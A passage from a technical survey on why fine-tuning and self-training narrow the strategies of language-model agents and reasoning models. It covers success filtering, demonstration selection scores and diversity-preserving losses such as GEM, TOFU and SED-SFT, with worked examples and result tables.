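Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the words and phrases in a model's responses to the same prompt overlapped. On short stories, overlap rose from 9–14 to 23–25 for five of the six models. It fell from 24.9 to 22.3 for Qwen3-8B, which may have lost variety earlier because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. On a second set of prompts, overlap rose for all six models. An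 automatic judge rated the fine-tuned models' responses higher on both sets, so the loss of variety came with better typical responses.

The evidence for the two causes is less direct. The researchers trained the same models with one altered loss meant to counter neglect and another meant to counter forgetting, and each usually produced more varied responses than ordinary SFT. But both losses also keep a model from becoming too confident, which would increase variety regardless of what had reduced it. A better test would compare how often each strategy appears in the demonstrations, the original model's responses and the student's responses. A strategy common in the demonstrations but rare in the student's responses would suggest an error in learning, while one that only the original model used would suggest forgetting.

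### What success filtering does

Success filtering changes the target before training starts. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the teacher produces trajectory $\tau$ on a task, and $P(\text{success})$ is its overall chance of success, then the filtered distribution is

$$p(\tau \mid \text{success}) = \frac{p(\tau)}{P(\text{success})}$$

for successful trajectories and zero for the rest. Filtering divides the probability of every successful trajectory by the same number, so their proportions do not change. If one successful trajectory was ten times as likely as another before filtering, it is still ten times as likely afterward.

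Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training identifies every correct trajectory, each one gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. They call this a bias toward likely solutions, since those gain the most in absolute terms. But the correct solutions keep the same relative proportions, so this effect alone does not make them less varied.

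Strategies are different, because each one covers many trajectories and not all of them succeed. If strategy $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of attempts at a task and succeeds with probability $s_i$, its share after filtering is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i s_i}{\sum_j w_j s_j}.$$

Suppose the teacher writes the wrapper in 70% of its attempts, with a success rate of 60%, and corrects the calls by hand in 30%, with a success rate of 30%. Out of 100 attempts, 42 are successful wrappers and 9 are successful manual corrections, so the wrapper's share of the filtered data is 82%. If a student copies this mixture exactly and then trains on its own successful attempts, the wrapper's share grows again. The table assumes that the two success rates stay the same:

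| Rounds of filtering | Wrapper | Manual correction | Success per attempt | Chance of trying manual correction in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 51% | 94% |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 55% | 79% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 57% | 56% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 58% | 34% |

Each round doubles the odds in favour of the wrapper, because its success rate is twice as high. This makes sense for an agent that gets one attempt, since the agent's success rate rises every round. It is a drawback when the agent gets repeated attempts at a task that needs the manual correction. Before filtering, eight attempts would almost certainly have included a manual correction, but after three rounds they probably will not.

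A student that learns from a fixed teacher goes through only the first round, so ordinary behaviour cloning narrows a model much less than repeated self-training does. The calculation also covers only a single task. If the training data includes tasks that only the manual correction can solve, every successful attempt at those tasks will use it, and a student that recognises them can learn when the correction is needed.

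For agents, filtering may also favour short routes. If every turn carries a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 20-turn wrapper succeeds 82% of the time and a 60-turn manual correction 55% of the time. If a teacher uses both equally often, the filtered data will contain about 60% wrappers and 40% manual corrections, even though both strategies are valid.

### Rare strategies in small samples

These calculations assume that developers collect enough attempts for every strategy to appear in its expected proportion. If the teacher uses a strategy 5% of the time, the chance that it appears in none of eight attempts at a task is $0.95^8$, or 66%. If the strategy also succeeds only 30% of the time, the chance that filtering leaves no examples of it is $0.985^8$, or 89%. Similarly, Gai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the less likely a correct trajectory is at the start, the less likely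 training is to reinforce it, because sampling may never find it.

Sampling alone does not reduce a rare strategy's average share across many tasks. A strategy with a 5% share still makes up about 5% of all unfiltered attempts, but it is absent from most tasks and overrepresented in a few. A student that treats similar tasks alike can learn that the strategy is an occasional option, while one that memorises what worked on each task loses the strategy on most of them. This is again the variance term in Skobelev and colleagues' formula, because the average is right but each individual distribution is too narrow.

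### Shrinking tails in repeated self-training

Filtering can remove difficult tasks as well as rare strategies, because a model that seldom solves a task produces few successful attempts to train on. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes this effect in models trained repeatedly on their own correct solutions to maths problems. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the four models ended up worse than after supervised fine-tuning on the original solutions.

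The models' own solutions were shorter and more predictable than the original data, and a smaller share of them dealt with difficult problems. When Ding and colleagues added a reference solution for each problem the model had failed to solve, performance improved. This shows that the missing examples mattered, but it doesn't show that the loss of variety had held the models back, because the reference solutions also taught them to solve new problems.

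More recent work suggests that drawing many more samples does little to help if they all come from the same narrow distribution. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to programming problems that it had solved in at most 2 of 64 attempts. In the standard method, the model wrote independent solutions. In two alternatives, it first proposed several different approaches, either by drawing a tree of possible decisions or by making a list, and then wrote a solution for each. At test time, every model received only the original problem. Pass@8 on problems of similar difficulty was:

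| Training data | Same benchmark | Two other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 4 independent samples per problem, correct ones kept | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| 64 independent samples per problem, correct ones kept | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 approaches from a tree, correct ones kept | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| 4 approaches from a list, correct ones kept | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| 4 approaches from a list, only *incorrect* ones kept | 12.5% | 5.4% |

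Four samples with different approaches were far more useful than 64 independent ones, and even incorrect solutions worked better than correct ones from independent sampling. Gurung and colleagues conclude that variety can matter more than correctness. But pass@1 on the original benchmark also rose from 0.5% to about 4%, so the models became better at solving the problems as well as more varied. Training on solutions that follow a deliberate plan may have improved the models' planning, which would also explain why incorrect solutions helped.

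How much the tails shrink over many rounds also depends on whether the older data is kept. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that repeated training on model output has different effects when new data replaces the old than when it is added to it. In the example with the two repairs, the share of manual corrections falls toward zero if each student trains only on the previous student's successes, but levels off at about 12% if half of every round's data comes from the original teacher's successful attempts. This assumes constant success rates and unlimited samples, and a real student could still lose a strategy that its small training set happened to omit. The paper's experiments cover a single round of self-training, so they do not show whether variety would remain stable over several.

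## Choosing which demonstrations to train on

A developer can change what the student learns by choosing which teacher recordings to train on. Developers usually select recordings by whether the attempt succeeded, but they can also consider whether the teacher worked well along the way and whether this particular student can learn from the recording. These choices affect which states the student sees in training and how many of the teacher's strategies remain in the data.

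### Success as the test

*CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested success filtering on terminal tasks by fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on either all 10,000 teacher trajectories or only the 6,000 that passed every test. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and demonstrations mostly from GPT-4.

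| Test | Share of trajectories that succeeded | Student trained on all | Student trained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 60% | 28.2% | 33.4% |
| WebShop, 11,338 trajectories | 36% | 37.2% | 46.4% |
| WebShop, 2,835 trajectories | 37% | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 53.0% | 61.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the student did better with less data. The Terminal-Bench difference alone is weak evidence, because with four attempts at each of 89 tasks, its standard error is about 3.5 points even if all the attempts were independent. The larger gains on WebShop and ScienceWorld make chance a less likely explanation. The tie came from the dataset with the fewest successes (1,045), so the benefit of extra examples may have offset the harm of copying failures.

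Failed attempts seem to do less harm as training data when the demonstrations are short. The teacher continuations described earlier, which were only a few turns long, worked about as well unfiltered as filtered. A few turns by a strong teacher are usually sensible even if the attempt later fails, but a complete failed trajectory includes the mistakes that made it fail.

Success filtering also determines which tasks the student sees. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the WebShop training tasks, so a student cloned from its successes had no demonstration of the other 65%. Lan and colleagues then let the student practise and added its own successes to the data, but about half of those tasks remained unsolved.

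The missing tasks required different behaviour. When nothing on the first page of results matched the request, the student often bought an unsuitable product instead of clicking "Next". GPT-4 did try "Next" in 16.8% of tasks, but it often failed later for some other reason, and the filter then discarded the whole attempt. Success filtering can therefore make covariate shift worse, because it removes examples of the teacher acting sensibly in the states where the student needs help.

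Hua and colleagues reduce this bias by giving the teacher a hint with the key steps and expected intermediate results, which the task description leaves out. They keep a task only if the teacher succeeds and a separate agent fails without the hint. The drawback is that the teacher acts on information the student will not have. It might go straight to a file that the student would have no reason to open. The researchers' ablations cover the files in the environment and the checks on tasks and tests, but not the hint, so they do not show how much this matters.

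### Getting value from failed attempts

To find the useful parts of a failed GPT-4 attempt, Lan and colleagues restore the environment to five evenly spaced points in the attempt and let the student continue from each. If the student fails from the start of the task but succeeds from one of these points, they conclude that GPT-4's actions up to that point were helpful. They then use those actions, followed by the student's own successful finish, as training targets.

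Suppose GPT-4 searches for a shirt, clicks "Next", and buys the wrong size. The student fails when it starts from the beginning because it never leaves the first page, but it buys the right shirt when it starts from the second page. The new training example contains GPT-4's search and click on "Next", followed by the student's purchase.

With six attempts per task in each round, this method solved 58.4% of WebShop tasks. A student that used the same six attempts to practise from the start, and trained on its successes, solved 53.6%. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 68.5% and 62.5%. The best WebShop result, 62.0%, also used attempts by the weaker GPT-3.5, and eleven student attempts per task instead of six.

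The method adds demonstrations for tasks that success filtering loses, but it adds little variety within a task. For each starting state, the researchers keep at most one solution, the one with the fewest teacher actions. This favours solutions close to what the student already does. The method also requires an environment that can be returned to any earlier state, which is easy in a simulated shop and much harder in a long software task with running services.

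An earlier method uses failures as examples of what to avoid. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, first clone a student from successful demonstrations and then let it attempt each training task. They pair each of its poorer attempts with the teacher's successful one and train on the pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes one text more likely relative to another. For a task $u$ with a successful trajectory $e_w$ and a failed one $e_l$, the loss is

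$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the student before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the scale.

At the start, the two policies are the same and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the log-probability of the success by 5 and lowering that of the failure by 5 reduces the loss to 0.31. Lowering the success by 5 and the failure by 15 has the same effect, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. DPO can therefore make a successful demonstration less likely, as long as the log-probability of the failed attempt falls further.

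Song and colleagues' method, ETO, raised a seven-billion-parameter student's average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on ScienceWorld tasks with unfamiliar variations. Adding the student's own successes to the demonstrations raised it only to 63.6 and 54.3. But when Lan and colleagues tested ETO, it did worse than plain cloning of successes, scoring 42.0% against 46.4% on the larger WebShop dataset. The difference in feedback may partly explain the conflicting results, since Lan and colleagues gave their agents only win-or-lose feedback, while Song and colleagues used partial credit on WebShop and ScienceWorld.

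One attraction of ETO for covariate shift is that the failed attempts contain states the student actually reaches. In those states, however, the loss can only discourage what the student did, without providing a better action. If the student in the library repair applies the broad patch, runs the full tests and then gives up, DPO discourages running the tests as well as applying the patch. Identical opening turns cancel out of the loss, but two long attempts rarely share many turns word for word.

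*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) keeps a failed trajectory and changes the task to one that the trajectory completes. For example, an agent asked to find a supplier below a price limit might compare seven suppliers and pick one that is slightly too expensive. The trajectory fails the original task, but it is a correct answer to a request to compare the seven suppliers. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning method that replaces the goal an agent missed with the one it reached.

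Ding's procedure starts by sorting the failures and discarding those with no useful result. A language model lists what the agent achieved in each remaining trajectory, and GPT-4o mini writes a natural request that the trajectory satisfies. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, must then confirm the match. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping, forum and other websites, this turned 3,000 failures into 2,144 new demonstrations for about $3. Human reviewers judged 2.9% of the sampled new request-trajectory pairs invalid.

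With these demonstrations, a seven-billion-parameter student's success rate on 200 held-out tasks rose from 17.8% to 26.5%. Across four models and two benchmarks, the gains ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 points. However, the relabelled data also made the training set about five times as large, since the comparison student learned from only 500 successes. When the failures were given random goals instead of suitable ones, the student still reached 20.4%. Accurate relabelling therefore accounts for about 6 of the 8.7 points, and the rest may come from extra practice with the websites and the action format.

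Relabelling increases the variety of tasks. Ding grouped the tasks into 18 types and found 14 of them among the relabelled demonstrations but only 11 among the original successes. These counts don't measure whether the student learns several ways of doing one task. The first round of failures also came from GPT-3.5, so the states were not ones the student had reached. In two further rounds, Ding relabelled the student's own failures, which raised its success rate to 27.9% and then 28.2%. Such small gains suggest that relabelling mainly provides more data.

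The method also depends on the failed attempt producing something a user might want. Attempts that ended in tool errors helped least, adding only about 2 points. A software patch that breaks other code would probably also be hard to relabel, since few users would ask for one.

### Filtering out poor work

A successful trajectory can still contain long stretches of unproductive work. Lauffer and colleagues filtered trajectories that the student had started and the teacher had finished. They first discarded those that failed the unit tests, then removed any in which the agent took exactly the same action three times in a row or issued at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.

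| | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories removed | 260 (8.46%) | 45 (3.63%) |
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
| Score without the filter | 11.0% | 36.4% |
| Score with the filter | 17.0% | 40.0% |

The smaller student scored 13.3% before this training, and its score rose with the filter but fell without it. Each student's gain from the filter amounts to 18 tasks. If the results were independent, that would be about two standard errors for the smaller student and a little over one for the larger. It would be surprising if 45 trajectories really lowered the larger student's score by 3.6 points, so chance may have contributed.

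Lauffer and colleagues argue that long runs of nearly identical actions have an outsized effect on the training gradient and teach the student to loop. Their failure analysis for the larger student does not support this. Without the filter, 13.6% of the attempts they analysed ended with no submission, and GPT-5 labelled 51.2% of these as loops. With the filter, 18.1% ended with no submission, and 53.7% of these were labelled as loops. The student trained on unfiltered data was therefore slightly less likely to fail by looping until it ran out of turns.

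The filter can also remove useful examples. If the student reads files 20 times in a row and the teacher then takes over and finds the bug, the trajectory shows how to get out of a loop, but the rules discard it. In this experiment, the harm from repetitive data evidently outweighed any benefit from such examples, but the balance could be different for recordings made by the teacher alone, which probably contain fewer loops. Filtering for success does not eliminate repetition by itself. Hua and colleagues trained on successes only, yet repeated steps were the main cause of 23% of their 32-billion-parameter student's failures, compared with at most 7% for four stronger models.

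In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose ranking successful coding trajectories by how the agent worked. Their score is a weighted average of seven measures, which a program can compute from the log without calling a language model. One measure checks whether the agent's stated intention matches its next action. Another checks whether the agent works on fewer and fewer files as it approaches a solution. A third is higher when the first successful edit comes between 20% and 50% of the way through the trajectory.

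The measure most relevant to recovery looks at what the agent does after an error. If the action at step $t$ produces an error, the next step gets the score

$$d_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_{t+1} \neq a_t] + J(F_{t+1}, F_t)\Big),$$

where $a_t$ is the type of action, $F_t$ the set of files it touches, and $J$ the share of all files touched in the two steps that only one of the steps touched. An agent whose edit fails gets 1 if it then reads a different file, 0.5 if it edits a different file, and 0 if it edits the same file again. The measure penalises stubborn repetition, but it also gives 0 to an agent that immediately corrects a typo in its edit.

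Li and colleagues scored 155,144 successful trajectories from a 480-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on different sets of 1,024 trajectories, none longer than 32,768 tokens.

| Demonstrations | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest scores, with lengths matched to the random set | 27.0% |
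| Highest scores | 27.6% |
| Best according to GPT-4o | 28.4% |

The 5.8-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is about two standard errors, but the 2.8-point advantage over random selection is only about one. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers saw no stable differences in preliminary tests with a seven-billion-parameter model. The score's clearest advantage is its low cost. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o would cost about $2,750 to judge all 38,382 eligible trajectories, whereas their program can score them all for less than a dollar.

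The student trained on the selected demonstrations took an average of 51 steps per task, compared with 58 for the student trained on random demonstrations, but it apparently did not learn to recover from errors. On the measure of behaviour after errors, the top-ranked demonstrations averaged 0.83, while the student trained on them scored 0.19 in its own attempts and the student trained on random demonstrations scored 0.27. Orderly trajectories may contain too few errors for the student to learn recovery from. The length limit makes this more likely, because it excludes long trajectories that, as the researchers acknowledge, may contain useful recoveries.

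Ranking can also make the data less varied. Li and colleagues tried another measure that passed their checks because it tended to distinguish successes from failures and did not merely track length. But when they included it in the score, 99.9% of the top thousand trajectories showed the same pattern on one yes-or-no behaviour, which would have left a student almost no examples of the alternative, so they dropped the measure. They also limited how many trajectories each task could supply. This protects the variety of tasks, but the ranking could still select only the highest-scoring of several repairs for the same bug.

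### Keeping the recovery and masking the mistake

Removing a whole trajectory because of one bad turn also removes whatever followed it. In the library repair, a filter that rejected the broad patch would lose the revert and the compatibility wrapper as well. *Step masking* keeps the trajectory but leaves selected turns out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}), \qquad m_t \in \{0,1\}.$$

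If $m_t$ is 0 for the broad patch and 1 for the other turns, the student is no longer trained to write the patch but still learns to revert it, because the patch and the failed tests remain in the history.

The bad turns are hard to find. Lan and colleagues also use the student's attempts from the restored points to locate them. If the student succeeds from one point in the teacher's attempt but fails from the next, they infer that the teacher did something harmful in between. They then look for a successful path from the later point and train only on the actions from that point onward.

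In one example, GPT-3.5 had to buy a wall lamp but clicked on a table lamp, then corrected the mistake by going back to the search page. The student model could complete this task from the start, but when it started on the table lamp's page, it failed to go back. The student should therefore be trained on the return to the search page but not on the click on the table lamp.

A single attempt from each point is an unreliable test. Suppose the student has a 50% chance of success from every point, so none of the teacher's actions affects its chances. Six attempts, one from the start and five from the restored points, would still include a success followed by a failure 89% of the time. Such false alarms probably do limited damage, because the training targets still come from attempts that succeeded.

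Lan and colleagues did not test masking separately from the rest of their method, so its benefit is uncertain. The closest evidence is an experiment by Lauffer and colleagues, in which masking all of the student's turns, good and bad, helped the larger student but not the smaller one.

Recoveries in teacher recordings also start from the teacher's mistakes, which may not be the ones the student makes. Lan and colleagues had the student continue from attempts by GPT-3.5 and by GPT-4, and training on the continuations from GPT-3.5's attempts consistently produced better students. They suggest that GPT-3.5's attempts contained more new material, since the student had already trained on GPT-4's successes. A weaker model's mistakes may also be more like those of an eight-billion-parameter student. If so, a weaker teacher could be the better source of recoveries, as long as developers mask its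 errors.

### What a particular student can learn

A successful, well-organised demonstration can still be a poor example for a particular student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on solutions to 5,000 maths problems from each of eleven teachers. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 91.1% on the test problems, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen teacher scored 87.3%. Yet a four-billion-parameter student scored 55.8% after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 61.9% after training on the Qwen teacher's. In these single-turn tasks, the model reasons at length and gives one answer, with no environment responding to it.

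A common way to choose demonstrations for a student model is to prefer those to which it already assigns high probability. This means choosing the trajectory with the lowest average *surprisal*, where a token's surprisal is its negative log-probability under the student. But the student has little to learn from a trajectory it could have written itself.

Yang and colleagues look for trajectories that the student finds unlikely but not strange. They use each token's *rank*, which is 1 for the token the student considers most likely, 2 for the next, and so on. Their *rank-surprisal ratio* for a trajectory $x$ is

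$$\text{RSR}(x) = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\,100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}_k},$$

and lower values are better. To see how it behaves, consider three trajectories in which every token has the same probability and rank:

| Trajectory | Probability of each token | Rank | Surprisal | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Second choice | 0.2 | 2 | 1.61 | 1.2 |
| Strange | 0.001 | 60 | 6.91 | 8.7 |

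Surprisal alone would select the familiar trajectory, whereas RSR selects the one made of the student's second-ranked tokens. That trajectory differs from what the student would usually write, but the student still ranks its tokens highly.

Across the eleven teachers, RSR had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' final scores, against 0.49 for surprisal and 0.23 for the teacher's own accuracy. Yang and colleagues then used it to choose one of 33 solutions to each problem, three from each teacher:

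| Student | Random | Lowest surprisal | Lowest RSR | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 70.2% | 73.4% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 22.1% | 23.5% | 28.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 45.7% | 46.4% | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 53.9% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27.9% | 28.9% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

RSR beat random selection by 6 to 8 points for every student. It was never more than 1.2 points better than using the best single teacher, so much of its benefit may come from avoiding unsuitable teachers. That is still useful, because finding the best teacher by trial requires a separate training run for each one. The correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.70 if the limit on ranks is 50 instead of 100, which suggests that developers may need to adjust the limit for other kinds of text.

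Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, start instead from how quickly a student's loss would fall. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls at the relative rate

$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\|^2}{\mathcal{L}}.$$

Computing this gradient for every candidate would be expensive, so they estimate its effect from the student's output probabilities. At each token, they take the squared distance between the student's probabilities and a vector with 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for all others. If $b_k$ is the average of this squared error over candidate $k$, and $\ell_k$ its average surprisal, their score simplifies to

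$$g_k = \frac{1}{\sum_i \ell_i}\left(2b_k - \ell_k\,\frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}\right).$$

Higher scores are better. A trajectory's score eventually falls as the trajectory becomes stranger, because the squared error cannot exceed 2 per token while surprisal has no upper limit. For a given probability of the teacher's token, the score is higher when the student concentrates the remaining probability on a few wrong tokens than when it spreads it over many. In the example above, if the student gives its most likely token a probability of 0.7 in both the second-choice and the strange trajectory, the familiar trajectory scores about 0.001, the second choice 0.21 and the strange one 0.10.

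Maximising the learning rate alone would put all the weight on one trajectory. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from equal weights. If they keep the best $B$ candidates, the weight of each is

$$q_k = \frac{g_k - g_{B+1}}{\sum_{j \le B}(g_j - g_{B+1})}.$$

With $B=2$ in the example, the second-choice trajectory gets 68% of the weight and the strange one 32%.

Yu and colleagues also tested their method on single-turn reasoning, again with 33 candidate solutions per problem. For a seven-billion-parameter student, the average scores on three maths tests and one science test were:

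| Selection | One solution per problem | Three solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.4% | 53.8% |
| RSR | 50.9% | 56.7% |
| LARK | 58.0% | 63.7% |

These scores count a question as solved if any of five answers is right, so they reward variety as well as accuracy. The effect is largest on the science test, GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. Five random guesses would include the right option 76% of the time, but with three solutions per problem, LARK's student reached only 67% and RSR's 57%. A better score on this test could mean only that the student varies its guesses more. On the three maths tests alone, LARK is still about 6 points ahead, though each figure comes from a single training run.

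The two studies disagree about some teachers. Yang and colleagues found that, for the same seven-billion-parameter student, solutions from two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 gave the three lowest average accuracies. In Yu and colleagues' study, those teachers gave some of the highest scores on a maths contest when a problem counted as solved if any of five answers was correct. Both results could be right if these teachers make a student's answers more varied but less often correct, though neither study measures how many distinct methods its students use. Differences in training could also explain the disagreement.

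### Fit, variety and unfamiliar states in agents

Choosing demonstrations by how well they fit the student can narrow the student's behavior, whichever score a developer uses. Suppose the teacher has recorded both library repairs, and at the token where they diverge the student gives the wrapper a probability of 0.8 and the manual correction 0.2. Selecting the lowest surprisal keeps the wrapper, which the student already prefers. RSR is 4.5 for the wrapper and 1.2 for the manual correction, so selecting the lowest RSR keeps the correction. If the student has the same preference on every task, either rule leaves only one repair in the data. RSR at least adds the repair the student was less likely to make, but developers would have to keep more than one candidate per task to preserve both.

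These scores also evaluate the teacher's actions in the teacher's own histories. A developer can use them to find a demonstration that might teach the student to write a wrapper, but not to determine whether the student would recover after its own patch failed. Testing that would require candidate corrections from states the student has reached. A developer could in principle apply RSR to such corrections, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on complete solutions to reasoning problems.

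Some evidence about fit comes from agents that work over several turns. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to divide a question into smaller ones before looking anything up. They first taught this to a three-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 4,500 of its trajectories and trained each one further with reinforcement learning. When they instead used 4,500 correct trajectories from a 72-billion-parameter model for fine-tuning, final accuracy was 1.4 points lower on average.

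Size may not be the reason, because the small model had been trained to plan this way and the large one had not had the same training. Qian and colleagues also selected the small model's trajectories for more than correctness, whereas they describe the large model's only as filtered for correct answers. They gave the small model's trajectories credit for varied search queries, then sampled evenly across trajectories with different numbers of searches. This keeps both short and long searches in the data, which simply ranking trajectories by quality or fit might not.

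## Training methods that preserve diversity

Careful selection can keep several strategies in the demonstrations, but the student may still lose some of them during fine-tuning. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the loss, averaging the weights of different checkpoints, and varying or annotating the training data. One recent method instead rewards variety during reinforcement learning.

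### Changing the loss

The ordinary SFT loss, cross-entropy, raises the probability of the recorded token at the expense of every other token. If the recording contains the compatibility wrapper, training makes the manual correction less likely along with the broken patch, and it keeps doing so until the student is certain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, propose a replacement called GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximisation. For a recorded token $y^*$ in context $c$, the loss is

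$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid c) + \sum_y q(y \mid c)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid c), \qquad q(y \mid c) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid c)^{1/\beta}}.$$

Here $q$ is a sharpened copy of the student's own distribution, $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, and the gradient computation treats $q$ as fixed.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as $-\beta \log q(y^* \mid c)$, which is cross-entropy applied to the sharpened copy. Training therefore makes the sharpened copy match the data, which leaves the student flatter than the data. Suppose a single token decides between the two library repairs, and 5% of the recordings use the manual correction. With $\beta = 0.7$, the value Li and colleagues chose, a fully trained student would use the manual correction 11% of the time. A perfect copy of the teacher would do the same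 if developers sampled from it at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. In practice, fine-tuning stops well before the student is fully trained, so GEM and a higher temperature can give different results.

Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU, combines GEM with a weighting from computer vision called focal loss, which gives more weight to examples a model predicts badly. If $p$ is the student's probability for the recorded token, TOFU multiplies the GEM gradient by

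$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, this factor is 1.16 at $p = 0.2$ but only 0.03 at $p = 0.9$. Training therefore concentrates on tokens to which the student still assigns low probability, including those that begin a rare strategy. The weighting also emphasizes the teacher's mistakes, because the student assigns them low probability too.

GEM has a different drawback. It flattens the distribution at every token, including those where only one choice is right. If the teacher has a 0.1% chance of writing an unwanted token at each of 300 positions in an action, it writes the whole action correctly 74% of the time. A fully trained GEM student would have a 0.8% chance at each position and get only 9% of actions right. Sampling at a lower temperature would fix this but also remove the extra variety.

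*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) therefore encourages variety only where the student seems to have real alternatives. It adds a penalty of $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ to cross-entropy, where $p$ is the student's probability for the target token. The penalty applies only at positions where the two most likely tokens have a low combined probability, which are about 30% of positions in the best setting. It multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $(1-p)(1+2p)$, which is above 1 when $p$ is below 0.5 and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1. This slows training on tokens the student already favours but never makes them less likely.

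An example from Li and colleagues shows how the losses differ. The model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the recording contains the third. It computes these probabilities from a score for each token, called a *logit*. The table shows how one training step changes each logit, before scaling by the learning rate. The last column shows the change for the recorded token later, when the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1.

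| Loss | Token at 0.4 | Token at 0.3 | Recorded token at 0.2 | Token at 0.1 | Recorded token at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 | +0.100 |
| GEM, $\beta = 0.7$ | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 | +0.042 |
| TOFU, $\gamma = 2$ | −0.53 | −0.35 | +0.96 | −0.07 | +0.001 |
| SED-SFT | −0.45 | −0.34 | +0.90 | −0.11 | +0.100 |

The losses act similarly while the student still prefers other tokens. Once it favours the recorded token, GEM raises that token's logit less than half as much as cross-entropy does, and TOFU hardly raises it at all. SED-SFT behaves like cross-entropy in the last column because the top two tokens have a combined probability of 1, so the penalty does not apply. This could be a weakness for agents, because the rule may also omit the penalty when the student has exactly two sound repairs to choose from.

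### Results before and after reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions. Training with GEM gave it a token entropy of 0.76, compared with 0.42 for cross-entropy. On short programming problems, pass@100 rose from 75.5% with cross-entropy to 82.5% with GEM, while accuracy without repeated sampling barely changed (32.6% against 32.7%). GEM also reduced forgetting, with the average score across six tests of general ability falling by 0.3 points during fine-tuning instead of 1.5.

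In Klypa and Cherednichenko's story-writing test, overlap between responses was 22–25 with cross-entropy, 11–13 with TOFU, and 11.5–14.3 with GEM. An automatic judge scored the TOFU stories only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale. A fourth loss, λ-PR, brought overlap below 6, but quality fell by more than a point for every model.

On maths, the results for GEM are surprising. These are averages over three models:

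| Test | Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | At least one attempt correct | 78.2% | 77.9% | 79.7% |
| | Average attempt correct | 46.9% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| Minerva | At least one attempt correct | 31.1% | 33.8% | 37.1% |
| | Average attempt correct | 13.2% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| GSM8K | At least one attempt correct | 79.0% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| | Average attempt correct | 54.2% | 56.1% | 48.7% |

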